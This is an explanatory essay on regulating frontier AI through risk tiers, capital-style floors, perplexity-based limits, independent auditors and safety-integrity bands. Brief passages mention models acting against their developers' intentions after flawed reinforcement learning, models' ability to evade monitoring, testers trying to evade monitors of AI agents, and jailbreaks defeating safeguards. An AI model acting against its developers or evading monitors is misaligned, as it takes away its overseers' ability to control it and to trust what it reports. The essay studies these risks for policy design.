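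Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that predicted 1 default for every 100 borrowers would have seen 1.5 to 2. They also found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, even though banks had to hold less capital against them.

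The gap between the banks' low forecasts and actual losses is hard to blame on the 2008 financial crisis, which hit borrowers under both approaches. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based approach, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier while telling the regulator otherwise. Large banks, which could afford the models, gained at the expense of smaller ones. The same might happen in frontier AI, since a rich developer can pay for a more elaborate argument that its model is safe.

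Banks were also much easier to check than AI developers would be. Supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them. They could also count defaults: among 10,000 loans, a default rate of 2 percent instead of 1 percent means 200 defaults instead of 100, which is visible within a year. If the developer in the reference case reported a risk of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, too few catastrophes would occur in the lifetime of anyone alive today to prove the figure wrong.

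In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these rules, agreed to limit how much a bank could gain from using its own models. The total a bank calculates with its models can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard approach. The European Union began phasing in this floor in January 2025, starting at 50 percent.

Suppose the standard approach requires £8 million of capital for each £100 million that a bank has lent, and the bank's models give £4 million. With the full floor, the bank must hold £5.8 million. It can still cut its requirement from £8 million to £5.8 million by understating its risk, but reporting a lower risk than that would not reduce the requirement further. If the loans really are as safe as the models estimate, the floor makes the bank hold £1.8 million more than its risk justifies. A separate rule requires capital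 of at least 3 percent of everything the bank has lent or invested, with no adjustment for risk.

Bank regulators therefore kept the smooth rule but added a fixed minimum that doesn't depend on the bank's honesty. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring a basic set of safeguards from every frontier developer, whatever its risk estimate.

### Deciding before or after

A developer can aim just below a tier only because it knows where the tier begins. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses whether lawmakers should settle what the law requires before people act or afterwards. Kaplow calls a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which leaves a court to decide what was excessive, a standard. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to find the right limit in advance, but a standard takes more work to use because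 drivers have to guess what a court will think and courts have to consider each case afresh. Rules therefore take less work overall when the same situation comes up often.

Tiers are rules in this sense, and ALARP is a standard. As an invented example, suppose a regulator would spend £5 million writing a detailed tier and £100,000 checking each model against it, or £600,000 judging each model without one. The tier saves £500,000 per model, so it recovers its cost after ten models. If the technology makes the tier obsolete after six, judging each model individually would have cost less. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, so this argument favours a standard there more than it would for road traffic.

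A developer can game a standard in a different way. It has no exact line to aim for, but it can argue about every assumption, and it knows more about its model than the regulator does. It may also misjudge what the standard requires and find out only after a catastrophe. A regulator could reduce that danger by ruling on the developer's argument before release.

Kaplow also notes that courts can turn a standard into something like a rule as their decisions accumulate. British regulators did roughly this when they began to recognise good practice under ALARP. A rule has to be clear to be worth the effort of writing. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government guidance that different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Phrases in company policies such as "meaningfully improved assistance" fail that test.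 Pistillo wants standards bodies to replace them with a common list of smaller abilities that lead up to the dangerous ones. A common list would also make it harder for a company to choose a definition that suits its model.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about whether a single number could serve as such a threshold. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If the piece that actually comes next gets a probability of 1 in 8 on average, the model's perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text.

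Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on November 22 that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they might help competitors. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

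Altman and Brockman propose a tier system with a shared measure. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures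 that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

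The second drawback is that a developer could game the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). The third is that developers facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

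Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a different measure for its own reasons, but the losses in the table are OpenAI's, and the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is hard to dismiss. Anthropic also had little to gain from its admission about its own training tasks, which makes the third argument more credible. Even if all developers were honest, their losses would be hard to compare, because each currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A common limit would require them to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

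Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. It may still be better than limits on computing power, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, so some of the most capable models could fall outside the law without anyone trying to avoid it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that year that laws relied on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods.

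Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to fake all four measures than one, particularly if any one of them could trigger a limit. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work within the companies and check the figures, since outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally.

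### Who makes the estimates, and who has to prove them

The tax and pollution studies suggest that a regulator should worry more about who supplies the numbers than about the formula. A developer has the best access to its model, so it will probably have to run many of the tests, but it has no special knowledge of how many terrorists want to start an epidemic. Caputo and colleagues think that governments are better placed to survey hostile groups, and that bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute should supply that part of the estimate. If a government sets those numbers for the whole industry, a developer can't skew them.

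OpenAI now supports compulsory independent assessment. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed two California bills in September, after they had passed the legislature. One would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. The results from Gujarat suggest that who pays an auditor matters as much as the auditor's qualifications. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign the assessors itself and repeat a sample of their tests. Caputo and colleagues warn that the industry can still gain influence over auditors and regulators, and that the pressure to cut corners will be greatest for the most capable models.

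The burden of proof should stay with the developer, as it does under ALARP, because otherwise a developer could benefit from not investigating. But the developer could still present only the favourable evidence, so assessors would need to see the tests it abandoned as well as those it finished.

Bank supervisors can punish some low estimates automatically. A bank's trading model forecasts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Under a Basel scheme from 1996, supervisors counted how often the bank's losses exceeded the forecast over 250 trading days. An accurate model would average 2.5 such days. Five or more such days normally raised the bank's capital requirement for trading, and ten raised it by a third.

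An AI regulator could copy this for frequent events. Each developer might forecast how many serious jailbreaks outside testers would find in the next three months, and one that kept guessing too low would face stricter limits. This would give developers a reason to estimate carefully one of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, though it wouldn't directly check their estimates of the catastrophe itself.

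Penalties also have to be large enough to deter cheating. In an earlier calculation for ALARP, a two-week delay cost a developer £38 million in profit. If a regulator catches one false estimate in ten, a fine below £380 million leaves a developer better off, on average, cheating to avoid that delay. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A regulator that could withhold permission to release a model would have a stronger threat, because a delay costs the developer money even if nobody proves dishonesty.

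### Tiers built from risk estimates

A regulator can combine tiers with a rule that scales safeguards continuously with risk. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm and describe two ways of attaching safeguards to them. In the first, a developer works within a risk budget. It estimates the risk from its model, then adds safeguards from a menu with known costs and effects until the model falls into an acceptable tier. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests might reduce successful misuse by 10 percent and cost $500,000. Auditors would check the result. Developers could choose the cheapest combination and would profit from inventing cheaper safeguards.

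In the second, the regulator requires particular safeguards in each tier whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. They suggest it could apply to protection against theft of a model's weights, for example. Mandated safeguards are harder to game, because an inspector can check whether the developer has installed them, but they are more wasteful when the developer has a better idea.

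Their menu depends on knowing how much risk each safeguard removes, and attackers can often get around safeguards. If a model would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards, Caputo and colleagues say the developer shouldn't release it until they are robust enough to keep attackers out. Evaluators would also classify a model again after release if circumstances changed, for instance if somebody discovered a new jailbreak, so that a developer couldn't rely indefinitely on one good test result.

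### Margins that grow with the error

Requiring 95 percent confidence that a model is below a tier boundary creates a safety margin, and Caputo and colleagues would vary the margin with the measurement error. For the earlier boundary of 3 in 10,000 a year, it works out as follows:

| Possible error either way (90% range) | Highest best estimate allowed in the lower tier |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 in 100,000 |
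| 10 times | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 times | 1 in 100,000 |

The reference case, with an estimated risk of 10 in 100,000, qualifies for the lower tier only if its developer can estimate the risk to within a factor of three. Better evidence lets a developer qualify at a higher estimated risk, which gives it a reason to pay for good tests.

Caputo and colleagues want larger margins in higher tiers, where mistakes would do more harm. If the regulator demanded 99 percent confidence there, a best estimate with a tenfold error would have to be a factor of about 26 below the boundary, instead of a factor of ten.

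Because of the margin, a developer can now cheat by exaggerating its precision as well as by lowering its estimate. Assessors could check for this by comparing the developer's past ranges with what later happened. If a developer gives 90 percent ranges for 20 test results and only ten results fall inside them, its ranges are too narrow, and the regulator could widen them for the next model.

### Bands ten times wide

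Safety Integrity Levels, the engineers' counterpart to AI tiers, show how to turn a continuous scale into tiers without much pretence of precision. Under the international standard IEC 61508, each level for a system that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, covers a tenfold band:

| Level | Chance that the system fails when needed | How many times it reduces the risk |
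|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To reach the British limit of 1 in 1 million a year, the developer in the reference case would have to reduce its risk a hundredfold, which is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. If the true risk could be ten times higher or lower, the necessary reduction could be anywhere from tenfold to a thousandfold, which spans both levels. A system can meet level 2 with only a hundredfold reduction, so a regulator that wanted to be sure of a thousandfold reduction would have to require level 3. A tenfold error therefore changes the requirement by only one level. Wide bands suit estimates as rough as those for AI, though a developer on a boundary still has a lot to gain from a small change in its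 estimate.

It is harder to show that an AI safeguard has reached its level than to show the same for a valve. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Software is harder to test, and IEC 61508 relies heavily on development methods that become stricter at each level. AI filters also face people trying to defeat them. A valve that fails once in 1,000 uses fails more or less at random, but an attacker who finds the one jailbreak in 1,000 that works can use it every time. A developer could also claim level 2 by stacking two level 1 safeguards, but the claim would be wrong if the same jailbreak defeated both.

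### A ceiling, a minimum and a duty to do more

A rule for frontier AI could combine a ceiling on risk that no developer may exceed, a minimum package of safeguards, and an ALARP duty to add others where they are worth the cost. Each part would limit how far developers could game another.

In the reference case, the ceiling might be a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000 of a catastrophe killing 10,000 people, and the developer must be 95 percent sure that its model's risk is below that. This ceiling is 500 times looser than the British limit for a chemical site and is only meant to illustrate the arithmetic. The minimum package includes the identity checks from the earlier comparison of safeguards, which remove 10 percent of the risk. The developer also considers the other two safeguards in that comparison, the £3 million filter that removes 50 percent and the restriction to vetted customers.

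If the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the top of the range for the unprotected model is 10 in 10,000, twice the ceiling. The identity checks lower it to 9 in 10,000. Under the ALARP duty, each percentage point of risk removed is again worth £200,000 a year, so the developer must install the filter but may refuse the vetting. The filter lowers the top of the range to 4 in 10,000, which is below the ceiling, so the developer can then release the model.

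A developer that wanted to avoid buying the filter could understate either the total risk or the share of it that the filter removes. If the developer supplied its own estimate of the total risk, any figure below 3 in 100,000 would make the filter no longer worth its price, and that figure would be hard to disprove. The regulator can prevent this by publishing the main assumptions itself, including the number of likely attackers, the deaths in a successful attack and the value of preventing each death. The developer would then have to claim that the filter removed less than 15 percent of the risk instead of 50. Assessors could check that claim by attacking the filter themselves and seeing how often it stopped them.

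The ceiling needs a political decision about how much risk is tolerable, and a way to turn that level of risk into something evaluators can test. The regulator could follow Koessler and colleagues' advice for companies, using the risk estimate to choose a capability score and then enforcing that score as the limit. This approach would fail if developers learned to hold their models' scores down, or if a dangerous ability appeared that none of the tests covered. A ceiling for each model would also let the total risk rise as companies released more models, unless the regulator lowered the ceiling or divided a fixed risk budget among the models.

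The minimum package needs a clear list and someone to keep it up to date. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a developer's estimate. It could fail if developers treated it as all they had to do, or if inspectors kept adding the latest company's safeguards without asking what they were worth, as happened in the nuclear ratchet. If the package applied only above a capability threshold, developers would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, though a weaker one than under tiers alone. The duty to add worthwhile safeguards would apply on both sides, so a developer that stayed below would save only the cost of safeguards the duty didn't already require.

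The duty to do more requires a list of the safeguards a developer has rejected, with the cost and effect of each. Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate the costs, especially those of delay. A regulator could refuse to count the cost of a delay if the developer could have built the safeguard while the model was still training. A mistake in the regulator's published assumptions would be more serious, because it would affect every developer at once. If there were ten times the assumed number of would-be attackers, each percentage point would be worth £2 million, and every developer in a similar position should have bought the vetting as well. The regulator would have to review its assumptions in public, and should expect developers to lobby for lower ones.

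The duty would be weakest against loss of control, because the regulator couldn't publish a reliable estimate of its probability and assessors couldn't measure how much a safeguard reduced it. Assessors could still check whether a developer monitored its AI agents, and send in people to try to evade the monitors, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. Protection against loss of control would have to come mostly from the minimum package.
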